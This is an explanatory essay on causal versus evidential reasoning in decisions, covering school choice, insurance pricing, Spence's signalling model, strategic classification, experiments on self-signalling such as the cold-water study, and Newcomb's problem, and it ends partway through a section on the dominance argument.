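Raw averages considerably overstated the difference a school makes, and adjustment removed most of the error. The economists warn that the lotteries mainly moved pupils between schools with similar estimated effects, so the test could have missed a moderate remaining bias.

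When the economists considered effectiveness alone, a school whose effect on mathematics scores was one standard deviation larger was 0.24 standard deviations more popular with parents. Once they held peer quality constant, that figure fell to −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, while the figure for peer quality stayed at about 0.44. They found the same pattern in every subgroup of families they examined, and adding measures of school safety and teachers' qualifications made little difference.

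Parents responded only to the part of a school's average exam results that came from its pupils, not to the part that came from its teaching. If they had simply taken the published results for effects, they would have responded equally to a point from either source. They may have wanted able classmates for their children for other reasons. Or they may have used able classmates as a sign of a good school, which was reasonable given the correlation of 0.59 and the lack of any measure of pupils' progress in the city's reports at the time.

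The sign families relied on led them to less effective schools than they could have chosen. The average first-choice school raised mathematics scores by 0.07 standard deviations compared with a typical school. If families had ranked schools by effectiveness, the figure would have been 0.43, and better matches between children and schools would have brought the total gain to more than half a standard deviation. One child could expect that gain by switching schools while everyone else stayed. If able classmates help each other learn, part of a school's measured effect comes from the children who attend it, so the effect would change if they all moved at once.

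## Choosing things that have a feature and giving things the feature

An insurer and a doctor who study the same records of herb-chewing should use different figures from them. Suppose the insurer pays 100 to every client who falls ill, and has room for 500 of the 1,000 people in the herb example. If it insures the 500 who don't chew, 90 will claim, compared with 210 if it insures the 500 who do. The herb's harmlessness makes no difference to the insurer, because the chewers it insures are still at higher risk because of their genes. The insurer should therefore use the evidential figures, which are a risk of 0.42 for chewers and 0.18 for everyone else.

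The doctor has a patient who asks whether to give up the herb. The patient's genes will be the same afterwards. The risk under intervention is 0.30 with the herb and 0.30 without it, so giving it up would cost the patient a pleasure worth 5 and prevent nothing. (A doctor who knows that this patient already chews should put the risk at 0.42, but it is 0.42 whether or not the patient stops.)

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright discusses a letter containing both kinds of claim in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). She received it from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. TIAA admitted that owning one of its life policies would not make her live longer, but said that its clients live longer, on average, than those of insurers who serve the general public. An actuary needs the second fact to set TIAA's prices, but it gives a teacher who hopes for a long life no reason to buy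 a policy.

Cartwright argues that only causal laws can separate effective strategies from useless ones. She proposes that a cause raises the probability of its effect in every group of cases that are alike in all the effect's other causes. Chewing fails this test among both carriers and non-carriers. But one must already know the other causes to form the groups, so the proposal does not reduce causation to correlation, and she does not claim that it does.

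### Why a causal decision theorist agrees with the insurer

A causal decision theorist would choose the same clients as an insurer who goes by conditional probabilities, though that method may look like evidential decision theory. The insurer intervenes on whether a client is accepted, but nobody intervenes on whether the client chews. The arrow from gene to chewing therefore stays in the graph, and chewing is still evidence about a client's genes.

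The overview *Causal decision theories* describes the causal calculation as imagining that only one's physical act changes, then running the laws of physics forwards. An insurer doesn't change the client's body by signing a policy, so a client who chews still has an 80% chance of being a carrier. The causal and evidential calculations therefore both give an expected claim of 42 for a chewer and 18 for anyone else.

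According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision-maker should consider an act's causal influence on a state, not the evidence the act provides for that state. An insurer can still use evidence it already has, such as a client's habits. Evidential and causal decision theory would disagree about this case only if accepting a client gave the insurer evidence about the client's health beyond what it already knew.

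A tidy second-hand car is more likely to have had a careful owner, and so to have a sound engine, which gives a buyer some reason to choose it. But cleaning a neglected car doesn't repair its engine.

The insurer still has to check that the records describe the clients it will get. People who apply for insurance may be less healthy than others with the same habits, and people who have insurance may take less care.

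### Decisions that need predictions and decisions that need effects

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two policymakers. One faces a drought, is considering a rain dance, and needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds, is considering an umbrella, and needs to know only how likely rain is. If π is the payoff, X₀ the choice and Y the outcome, then

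dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The left side is how much the payoff changes with the choice. The first term on the right is the direct value of the choice at a given level of the outcome. An umbrella is worth a lot in rain and little in sunshine, so this term requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the choice's effect on the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters, and it requires a causal estimate. The second term is zero for umbrellas, which don't affect the rain, and the first is zero for rain dances, which are worth nothing in themselves. The insurer's decision is like the umbrella's, because accepting a client doesn't change the client's health, but the cost of accepting them depends on it.

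The main example in Kleinberg and colleagues is hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program for the elderly. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it does little for someone who dies within the year. The economists used 3,305 variables from patients' earlier insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients did, but among the 10% with the highest predicted risk the figure was 24%. In a simulation, the economists gave the high-risk patients' operations to eligible patients of medium risk instead. This avoided 10,512 futile operations and freed $158 million a year, but it also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived.

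The prediction can be useful even if none of the 3,305 variables causes death. But the decision still depends on the causal claim that surgery improves the lives of patients who survive, which the economists take as established. They also excluded deaths in the first month, since the operation may cause some of them. The ranking would be misleading if the patients nearest death had the most to gain from a new joint. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as more visits to doctors about joint pain, and found no significant difference.

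Other decisions depend on both a prediction and a causal effect. Suppose a drug costs 15 and halves anyone's risk of the illness in the herb example. It reduces expected losses by 21 for a chewer and by 9 for a non-chewer, so a health service that can't test for the gene should give the drug only to chewers. The service needs the correlation between chewing and the illness to decide whom to treat, and the drug's effect to decide whether treatment is worth the money, but it doesn't need to know the effect of chewing.

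### Spence's model of education

In these cases the feature existed before anyone used it to choose. People may also acquire a feature because others use it to choose. The economist Michael Spence modelled this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He divides the characteristics an employer can see into signals, such as education, which the applicant can alter, and indices, such as age, which the applicant can't.

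There are two groups of workers. Each worker in the first group produces 1, and each worker in the second produces 2. When hiring, the employer can't tell which group a worker belongs to but can see how much education, y, the worker has. Getting y units of education costs a worker in the first group y, in money and effort, and a worker in the second group y/2. By assumption, education adds nothing to what a worker produces.

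Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least y* units of education produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and pays wages to match. Nobody then has a reason to get any amount except zero or exactly y*. A low-productivity worker stays uneducated if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. A high-productivity worker gets the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer's belief turns out to be true. With a required level of 1.5, the workers' wages minus their education costs are:

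| | No education | Education of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Produces 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Produces 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

Education is excellent evidence of productivity for the employer, who can expect an output of 2 from an applicant who has it and 1 from an applicant who doesn't. But an employer who paid to educate existing staff would get no extra output from them. For the worker, education raises the wage from 1 to 2. This is true even for a low-productivity worker, although the cost of education would exceed the gain. The causal value of education is therefore 1 if the outcome is the worker's wage and 0 if it is the worker's output.

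Education can be a pure loss for workers as a whole. If employers couldn't see education, they would pay everyone the average product. With equal groups, that is 1.5, which is more than either group ends up with in the table. Output is the same in both cases, so the difference in workers' total income after education costs is what the productive workers spent on education. If the productive workers are a minority, they may gain from signalling. When they make up a fifth of the population, the average product is 1.2, and with a required education level of 1.2 they end up with 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The other four fifths get 1 instead of 1.2.

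Spence accepts that the social return to education may not be zero in a real economy, where education may help sort people into the right jobs and this sorting may raise output. Even so, raising the required level of education from 1.1 to 1.9 would improve the sorting "not one bit" and would only cost more. In a lecture on the model, the economist David Autor concludes more generally that a free market can supply too much information, because the person who discloses it may gain even when its benefit to society is less than its cost.

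The model also has outcomes in which education is uninformative. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education has low productivity. A worker with less than that would earn 1, while a worker with 0.4 units earns the average of 1.5 at a cost of at most 0.4. Everyone therefore gets 0.4 units. Learning that an applicant has them gives the employer no information about productivity, but getting them still raises each worker's wage by 0.5. The employer never sees an applicant with less education, so nothing contradicts the assumption about such applicants.

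### How responses change a correlation

If the insurer now covers all 1,000 people and charges each group its expected claims per person, chewers pay 42 and the rest pay 18. If money and utility are on the same scale, a chewer can save 24 by giving up a pleasure worth 5, so all 500 chewers stop. The insurer then collects 18 from everyone, or 18,000 in total, but still pays 300 claims of 100, or 30,000. Not chewing is no longer a sign of good genes, because the carriers don't chew either.

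If the insurer had charged chewers only 4 more than the others, nobody would have changed their habits. Premiums of 32 and 28 would have covered the claims, and the correlation would have remained. The cost of acquiring a feature limits how much one can reward it before people without the underlying trait acquire it too. Here the limit is 5, although the original records seemed to justify a discount of 24.

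A response can also strengthen a correlation. Suppose that carriers crave the herb, and giving it up costs a carrier 40 and a non-carrier 5. At premiums of 42 and 18, only the non-carriers stop. The remaining 400 chewers are all carriers, and half of them fall ill. Of the 600 people who don't chew, 100 (about 17%) fall ill. The gap in risk has grown from 24 points to 33. Even if the insurer raises the difference in premiums to match, stopping isn't worth it for a carrier, because it costs 40. The example meets Spence's condition that a signal can keep its meaning only if it costs less for people who have the trait, though he adds that this is not always enough.

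Written job applications met this condition until language models, the programs behind tools such as ChatGPT, let anyone write a well-tailored one quickly. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a price and a short written proposal. Before the models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring took time, and workers who spent more time applying were more likely to complete the job if hired. In applications sent after March 2024, one standard deviation was worth only about $15, even though it had become a larger difference in tailoring. Tailoring also no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken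 less time on average.

The separate paper *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers the months around that tool's launch in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which depend on past work on the site, rose by 22%. A work history is close to what Spence calls an index, since an applicant can't change it in time for the next job. Relying on work history puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have none.

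It is less clear how much harm the loss of the signal did. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated a market with no written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers lost about 4% of their total gains even though they no longer spent time writing, whereas in Spence's example with equal groups, everyone would be better off without the signal. More able workers tended to need higher pay to take a job, so they lost out to cheaper bidders once employers couldn't recognise them. Cui and colleagues studied the actual market and found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. Their data stop five months after the launch, so they can't rule out slower effects.

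### Gaming and improvement

When the chewers gave up the herb, their health stayed the same. Other responses change the outcome as well as the sign. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. This makes them better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled people just happen to contribute more.

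Miller and colleagues assume that each person makes whatever change brings the largest reward after subtracting its cost. They define the improvement a rule produces as the average outcome after people respond minus the average before. A rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. The insurer's discount produces no improvement in health, so by this definition it encourages gaming, although none of the chewers deceived anyone.

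A rule can improve outcomes by rewarding a feature that does not cause them. Miller and colleagues give an example that can be read as practice raising skill and skill raising a test score, which is all the employer looks at. Suppose that raising the score by one unit takes 0.625 units of effort without practice, but 0.5 if the applicant also does half a unit of practice, because practice makes the test easier. (These figures fit the cost formula in their example.) Applicants will choose to practise, and their skill will rise by half a unit, even though the score has no effect on skill. Whether the rule improves skill therefore depends as much on these costs as on what causes what. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every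 way of gaming.

Their main theorem connects incentives with causal inference. Suppose a method could take any set of correlations, along with how hard each feature is to change, and either produce a rule that encourages improvement or correctly report that none exists. That method could also find the direction of causation between two directly linked features, A and B. It would be asked for a rule that improves B when people can change A without effort and can't change anything else. If A causes B, such a rule exists. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so the method has to report that there is no such rule. Repeating the test for each linked pair would reveal all the directions. Since correlations alone generally can't settle those directions, they can't be enough to design good incentives either.

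The proof assumes that whenever one feature causes another, some change to the first would raise the average of the second. This is true in a wide class of models, but not in all. The theorem also applies to a method that works for every set of costs, so an employer might still find one good rule by luck. Miller and colleagues say their results are not "hardness results per se", because experiments and other causal methods can supply the missing knowledge.

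*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) treats people's responses as such an experiment. Its decision-maker doesn't know at first which features affect the outcome, and finds out by watching what happens when people change them. The insurer could have learned from its costly discount in the same way. When all the chewers stopped, 300 people still fell ill. If chewing had caused the extra illness, only 180 would have fallen ill, and premiums of 18 would have covered the claims exactly.

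*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which choosing by causal features alone produces no errors. In its example, a lender predicts repayment from income, which affects it, and education, which is correlated with it only through social background. Rewarding education may lead applicants to put effort into something that doesn't help them repay. The lender can instead require an income so high that anyone who reaches it will repay, whatever their background. Applicants whose repayment was uncertain then raise their incomes to that level, and the lender makes no errors.

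The proof requires that income and background fully determine repayment, and that everyone in the uncertain range is able and willing to reach the required income. Few lenders could be sure of this, and Góis and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data. They also show that when the conditions fail, ignoring a spurious feature makes decisions less accurate because it discards information. A decision-maker has to weigh that loss of accuracy against the errors that arise when people change the feature in response. If the herb-chewers couldn't give up their habit, an insurer with room for 500 clients would expect 150 claims if it ignored chewing, compared with 90 if it took chewing into account.

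## Wanting and producing signs of good outcomes

The chewers who gave up the herb for a lower premium saved money. A chewer with no insurance might be tempted to give it up too, just because people who don't chew tend to have good genes and the chewer would like to be one of them. Distinguishing three ways a thing can be good helps show whether that is a reason to stop.

A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, as pleasure is. It has instrumental value if it causes something good, as a visit to the dentist does. It has signatory value if it is good because of what it indicates. A patient is right to be pleased with a clear X-ray because it indicates good health, even though it doesn't cause it. All three kinds count towards a feature's evidential value, while only final and instrumental value count towards its causal value. In the herb example, the +5 for the pleasure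 of chewing is final value, and the −24 from the correlation with the gene is signatory value.

People can be glad to find a sign, want it, or set out to produce it. In *On Giving Yourself a Sign* (2024), the philosopher Justin Dealy describes Tom, who has texted his crush Judy to ask whether she likes him. Tom would be glad to find the reply "yes". He wants that reply before any reply comes, but only because it would show that she likes him. Dealy calls this a signatory desire, a term he takes from Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. A desire for one thing is signatory if it comes from a desire for something else and a belief that the first thing is a sign, but not a cause, of the second. But Tom doesn't want to type the "yes" on Judy's phone himself.

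Dealy argues that wanting a sign is different from wanting to know something. Suppose hackers have encrypted Tom's messages so that nobody will ever read them. Tom still hopes that there is a "yes" among them, though he could never learn anything from it.

### The believer in predestination

Suppose a man believes that God decided before anyone was born who would be saved, and that nothing people do can change the decision. He also believes that the saved tend to live strictly and do good deeds. For him, good deeds are a sign of salvation but not a means to it.

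In an invented example, half of all people are saved. Of the saved, 90% live strictly, compared with 30% of the rest. Salvation is worth 1,000, and living strictly means giving up comfort worth 20. Among 1,000 people, 450 of the 600 who live strictly are saved, as are 50 of the 400 who live easily.

| | Chance of salvation on learning it | Evidential value | Chance of salvation on bringing it about | Causal value |
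|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict life | 75% | 730 | 50% | 480 |
| Easy life | 12.5% | 125 | 50% | 500 |

The believer would be very glad to find that he lives strictly, and it makes sense for him to hope that he does. Evidential decision theory also recommends that he live strictly, which the philosopher David Lewis would have dismissed as managing the news. Causal decision theory recommends the easy life instead.

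But these percentages describe people in general, who live strictly for many reasons. The believer needs to know what proportion of people who live strictly *in order to have the sign* are saved. If, according to his doctrine, the saved do good out of love, deeds done for reassurance may not be evidence of salvation. Suppose people who reason as he does have a 50% chance of salvation whichever life they choose. The evidential values are then 480 for the strict life and 500 for the easy one, the same as the causal values, so the easy life is better under both theories. The tickle defence of evidential decision theory starts from this kind of reasoning.

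### Dealy's case for producing a sign

Dealy argues that a desire for a sign can give a person a subjective reason to produce it, meaning a reason that depends on what the person believes. For example, if Bernie wants a gin and tonic and thinks his glass contains one, he has a subjective reason to take a sip, even if the glass is full of petrol. The argument relies on the means-end principle that a person has a subjective reason for an action, grounded in a desire and a belief, exactly when they desire some result and believe that the action is, or might be, a means to it.

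Donny believes that a highly reliable predictor has posted him a million dollars if and only if she predicted that he would bowl a strike tonight. He wants to bowl a strike only as a sign that the money is coming. He expects no pleasure from it and thinks it would keep him awake all night with worry. Bowling is a means to a strike, so by the principle he has a reason to bowl. The principle requires only that he want the strike, whatever his grounds, so it applies even though bowling is not a means to the money. Dealy adds that if Donny had no reason to stay at home and stayed there anyway, we could fairly criticise him for passing up the one thing he wanted and could get.

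One objection is that people never really want mere signs of good outcomes. The philosopher David Chan imagines John, who is afraid of dogs but looks forward to seeing a certain dog come round the corner because the woman he loves will be walking it. Chan says that the thought of the woman pleases John, not the sight of the dog, and that he wouldn't be disappointed if she came alone. Dealy replies that the sight of the dog can please John too. He also points to his own hope, in November 2020, that Joe Biden would win Michigan. He daydreamed about it and searched the news for it, though he cared about Michigan only for the sake of the presidency. This example shows that people can strongly want things they don't value for their own sake, but it is weaker evidence that they can want mere signs, because winning Michigan would help to *cause* a Biden presidency.

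Dealy rejects the simpler principle that one has a reason to do anything that would itself be a sign of something one wants. He thinks rational action aims to make the world the way one wants it. In practice, though, the two principles rarely differ. Someone who wants to perform an act because it would be a good sign already has a reason under Dealy's principle, since performing an act is trivially a means to having performed it. The principles differ over a person Dealy calls a "stoic causalist", who recognises that an act would be a good sign but has no desire to do it. Dealy thinks this person has no reason to act and need not be irrational.

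Even when people want signs of good outcomes, the reasons this desire gives them are of an inferior kind. Dealy says that things wanted for their own sake can trump these reasons. This happens when the reasons based on desires derived from other desires fall below some threshold of weight and the person's basic desires favour a different option. The trumped reasons are then ignored rather than weighed against the others.

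In Dealy's example, Walter believes that a predictor who is right about 90% of the time has sent him a coupon for a meal worth 10 units of pleasure if she predicted that he would not bowl today. If he goes bowling, his friends will buy him a meal worth 9 units. Staying at home would give him a 90% reliable sign of 10 units, while bowling would cause 9. Dealy says Walter must go bowling, because it is irrational to pursue a powerless sign of one's ends instead of the ends themselves when the two desires are about equally strong. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer if Walter can enjoy both meals. Bowling leaves a 10% chance of the coupon, so its evidential value is 9 + 1 = 10, compared with 9 for staying at home.

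Another example is meant to separate Dealy's view from both causal and evidential decision theory. A man called the Dude believes that a predictor has sent him either a spa pass, worth 10 to him, if she predicted that he would bowl at Alley A, or $8, worth 1 to him, if she predicted Alley B. He would get 9 units of pleasure from the atmosphere at Alley B, 9 from a bath at home, and none from Alley A. According to Dealy, the sign of the spa pass is trumped, but the sign of the $8 breaks the tie between Alley B and the bath, so the Dude should go to Alley B. Causal decision theory permits either Alley B or the bath. Dealy says that evidential decision theory permits either alley, since each is worth about 10.

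That is right if the predictor almost never errs, but Dealy sets her reliability at 90%. If her errors are split evenly between the other two options, the evidential values are about 10.4 for Alley B, 9.5 for the bath and 9 for Alley A. Dealy's answer then matches that of evidential decision theory, and he differs from causal decision theory only in using signs to break ties.

The believer in predestination is a harder test, because his desire for a sign of salvation would be far stronger than his desire for comfort. If the threshold is low enough for that desire to pass, he may have most reason to live strictly. If no desire for a sign could pass it, he should live comfortably. Dealy's account doesn't settle the case, because he deliberately leaves the threshold open and allows that it may be infinite.

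### Signs that lose their meaning

Donny's strike is still a good sign when he bowls it on purpose, because the predictor was forecasting what he would do on purpose. Most signs stop being evidence when someone produces them deliberately. If a job applicant puts a fake interview invitation in their own inbox, it is not evidence of the employer's opinion of them. Dealy calls such a sign a "dud". In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, the psychologists Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) state the general rule, which also applies to the barometer needle, that an event fixed by intervention is no longer evidence about its normal causes.

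Dealy's argument gives nobody a reason to make duds. A signatory desire lasts only while the person believes that the thing they want is a sign. The applicant wants an email that the employer has sent, and cannot get that by typing one.

The same applies to the herb-chewer who would like to be a non-chewer. Stopping leaves the risk at 42%, so a chewer who stopped to get the good news could take comfort in having stopped only by overlooking why they did it.

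### The cold-water experiment

People may sometimes overlook that a sign of a good outcome need not cause it. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose acts that indicate good outcomes without causing them. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates put a forearm into a chest of circulating cold water and kept it there until they could no longer bear the pain. Most lasted only 30 or 40 seconds, according to the summary *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023).

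The experimenters then told the students that there are two types of heart, one linked to poorer health and a shorter life, and showed them charts of lifespans for each type. They said that one could tell the types apart by how exercise changes a person's tolerance of cold water. They told half the students that tolerance rises after exercise in people with the healthy heart, and the other half that it falls. Everyone then pedalled an exercise bicycle for a minute and put an arm back in the water.

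Most of the students shifted in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Those told that higher tolerance was the good sign tended to hold out longer, and those told the opposite tended to pull out sooner. Telling the groups opposite things was important because exercise, or having already felt the cold once, might by itself change how long people last, but neither would move the two groups in opposite directions. The sample was small, however, with only 38 students.

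Most of the students also denied trying to change their tolerance. The psychologists concluded that many of them believed both that they had tried and that they had not, and were unaware of the first belief. They attributed this lack of awareness to the students' "desire to accept the diagnosis implied by their behavior". They suggested that the denial may have been easier because most people think pain thresholds aren't under voluntary control.

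In *Real Self-Deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1998) accepts that many students tried to shift their tolerance and that most of the denials were sincere, but he sees no need to suppose that the students also believed, at some level, that they were trying. He argues that their behaviour can be explained by their wanting a healthy heart and believing that a certain change in tolerance would be evidence of one. Mele compares them to a woman who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love, but who believes that she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer.

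Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, think that this account requires motivation to do more than it plausibly can. Whatever shifted the students' tolerance had to register both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they needed to last. It produced the evidence as well as biasing how they read it. Mele could answer that a process can be sensitive to both quantities without amounting to a belief about them. The experiment can't decide between the two accounts because it measured only how long people lasted and what they said.

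The students' denials matter more to the question of evidential choice than the explanation for them. An agent in evidential decision theory knows which act they are choosing and why. A student who admitted holding out to get a good result would have had little reason to trust the diagnosis. The students who denied it acted as if the sign were valuable, but they seem to have avoided thinking of themselves as its source.

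### The voting experiment

In Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment, participants knew they were making a choice. Each of 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which kind of voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Only one theory allowed students to imagine that, by voting, they could induce like-minded people to vote. A student's own vote had the same causal effect under both theories. More students said they would vote after reading the theory under which their vote was a sign of how like-minded people would act.

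Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that 60% or 40% of her party's supporters will turn out, and that the party will win with the higher turnout and lose with the lower. If she regards herself as a typical supporter, her decision whether to vote is evidence about what the others will do. The probability of the higher turnout is 0.6 given that she votes and 0.4 given that she doesn't. A win is therefore 20 percentage points more likely given that she votes, although one extra vote almost never changes the result. This example has the same structure as the coin of unknown bias, with her vote as the first toss.

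The experiment shows that information about what a vote indicates can change people's stated intentions. It is weaker evidence about whether they would vote in bad weather, because the students only reported what they would do, and saying that one would vote takes no effort.

### When people treat a choice as an intervention

Later experiments have found that people often ignore a correlation when they know that it isn't causal. *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007) describes one, a 2005 study by Sloman and Hagmayer. Participants learned that an action and a desirable result tended to go together. Some also learned that the action caused the result, and others that a third factor caused both. Participants wanted to take the action when it caused the result, but were comparatively indifferent when a third factor caused both.

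*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reported four more experiments, in which participants reasoned as a causal decision theorist does. In the first two, they chose according to the causal structure of the situation rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they drew similar conclusions from a choice and from an intervention by someone else.

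Nichols and Danks asked whether people can also act on causes they have to work out from data. They showed 48 students a series of plants treated with two fertilisers, then asked each student to choose a fertiliser and paid them $1 if it made a plant bloom. When only one fertiliser worked, 45 of the 48 chose it. When both worked but one was much stronger, 39 chose the stronger one. The students learned impressively well, but the results don't bear on the dispute between the two decision theories, because the fertiliser with the higher causal value also had the higher evidential value. Hagmayer and Meder likewise found that people's choices in repeated decisions closely followed their beliefs about causes.

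These findings seem to conflict with the cold-water result. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, proposed that people deceive themselves when they intervene but can still see their action as something they only observed. In four experiments, participants tracked dots as quickly as they could. The experimenters told some that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Participants shifted their speed in the flattering direction when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values.

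In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach and co-authors ran a close variant of the cold-water experiment. Women changed their pain tolerance in the direction that supposedly predicted good skin later in life, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. A second experiment found the same pattern in a search for hidden pictures, where performance was presented as a sign of self-control.

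The psychologists explain this with a "mixed belief" model. People are unsure how much of an action was freely chosen and how much came from factors outside their control, and they shift their belief between the two to suit themselves. Suppose a long spell in cold water means an 80% chance of a healthy heart if it was involuntary, but only the usual 50% if it was deliberate. Someone who thinks it was 90% likely to be involuntary would put the chance of a healthy heart at 77%, compared with 56% for someone who thinks it was 20% likely. Precise feedback would make the higher figure hard to believe, because people could see that they had changed their behaviour.

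On this account, people in both lines of research understand that a deliberately produced sign is not evidence of a good outcome, but they differ in how easily they can tell that they produced it.

### Other explanations for sign-seeking

The cold-water students may have wanted to look healthy to the people running the experiment. That wish would have moved each group in the same direction as a wish for good news, so giving the groups opposite instructions doesn't distinguish the two motives. The dot-tracking results count slightly against the wish to impress, since a person could impress an experimenter with a precise score as well as with a vague one. But precise scores may make cheating more obvious, and people who want to make a good impression would avoid obvious cheating. Denying effort is as consistent with a wish to impress others as it is with self-deception.

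Some participants may have believed in a causal link that the experimenters had not intended. A student might have thought that enduring the cold would train the heart, although this could not explain why others pulled their arms out sooner. This possibility is more serious in the voting experiment, where students given the helpful theory could imagine that they could *induce* others to vote. Anyone who believed that would be acting on causal value, but would be mistaken about the causes. Archived student notes on a later paper by the same psychologists, *Contrasting rational and psychological analyses of political choice*, similarly explain the voter's illusion by saying that people perceive correlations as causation.

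A third possibility is that the good news was itself a benefit. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec use a model in which a person doesn't know some important fact about themselves, θ, and learns about it from their own choice, x:

Total utility of x = u(x, θ) + λ × the sum, over all possible values t of θ, of v(t) × P(t | x)

The first term is the ordinary pleasure or pain of the choice, given what θ actually is. In the second, v(t) is how good it would feel to discover that θ is t, P(t | x) is the probability of t given the choice x, and λ is the weight the person gives to such discoveries. If discovering a healthy heart is worth 100, discovering an unhealthy one is worth 0, and holding out longer raises the probability of a healthy heart from 0.5 to 0.7, the second term rises by 20λ. A student would then endure 5 more units of pain if λ were above 0.25.

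In their own experiment, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec repeatedly asked people to assess how well they were doing in a competitive sorting task. These assessments could not improve anyone's performance, yet financial incentives reliably led people to deceive themselves, and the size of the incentive affected how much they did so. People who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident, which suggests that self-deception becomes less comforting when it is too obvious.

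If v measures relief, holding out *causes* something good, and a causal decision theorist who counts peace of mind as an outcome could recommend holding out. Donny's case rules this out by stipulating that a strike would only make him anxious. Experimenters can't rule it out so easily, since people usually know what they have just done and can take comfort in it immediately.

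## Arguments for choosing by causal value

Causal decision theorists hold that there is no reason to produce a good sign if it brings no comfort and is valuable only for what it indicates. Since the 1970s they have argued for this by describing people who give up something they want for the sake of such a sign, and asking whether that looks sensible.

### Solomon and the smoking gene

Gibbard and Harper's example is King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife. Solomon has read that some kings have charisma and others don't, and that nobody can acquire it as an adult. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and rarely lose their thrones. Kings without charisma tend to act unjustly and often fall to revolts. Their injustices don't cause the revolts, though. Their shifty manner does. Solomon doesn't know which kind of king he is, but he knows that sending for the woman would be unjust.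 (The example gives him no concern for justice itself, or for what she and her husband might want.)

Sending for the woman would be evidence that Solomon may lose his throne, so abstaining has the higher evidential value if he cares enough about keeping it. But he wants her, and sending for her would not endanger the throne. If he has charisma, he is as safe with her as without her, and if he lacks it, abstaining won't improve his manner. Gibbard and Harper conclude that he should send for her.

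The smoking-gene case supports the same conclusion. Suppose the tobacco companies were right that a gene causes smokers' cancers, and a woman who enjoys smoking is waiting for the result of a genetic test. She may as well smoke whatever the result, because stopping wouldn't help if she has the gene and smoking is harmless if she doesn't. It would be odd for her to abstain just because she doesn't know the result yet.

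In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce applies the argument to his own readers. He tells them that a "patsy gene" makes its carriers both fond of decision theory and bad at choosing, and that readers have the gene if and only if they turn to page 3 of his book. Those who read on enjoy finding the fallacies. Stopping on page 2 would be excellent news about a reader's genes but would not change them. Joyce thinks it is clearly irrational to give up the fun for such news. He reported in 1999 that most decision theorists, though not all, sided with causal theory where it disagrees with evidential theory.

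Many evidentialists also think that Solomon should send for the woman. They argue that their theory recommends this too, because Solomon already knows how much he wants her, and that may give him all the evidence his choice could (the tickle defence). If they are right, the example doesn't distinguish the two theories. A better test would be a case in which the choice itself is the evidence, however the person arrives at it.

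### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case, and Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both, and the agent knows all this.

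| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. The evidential values are:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, by a huge margin. Taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

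For the causal values, let p be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Taking a box today can't alter what the predictor did yesterday, so p is the same for both acts:

One box: p × 1,000,000

Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever p is. An agent who thinks the million is as likely to be there as not would value taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000.

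### The dominance argument

One can argue for taking both boxes without any probabilities:

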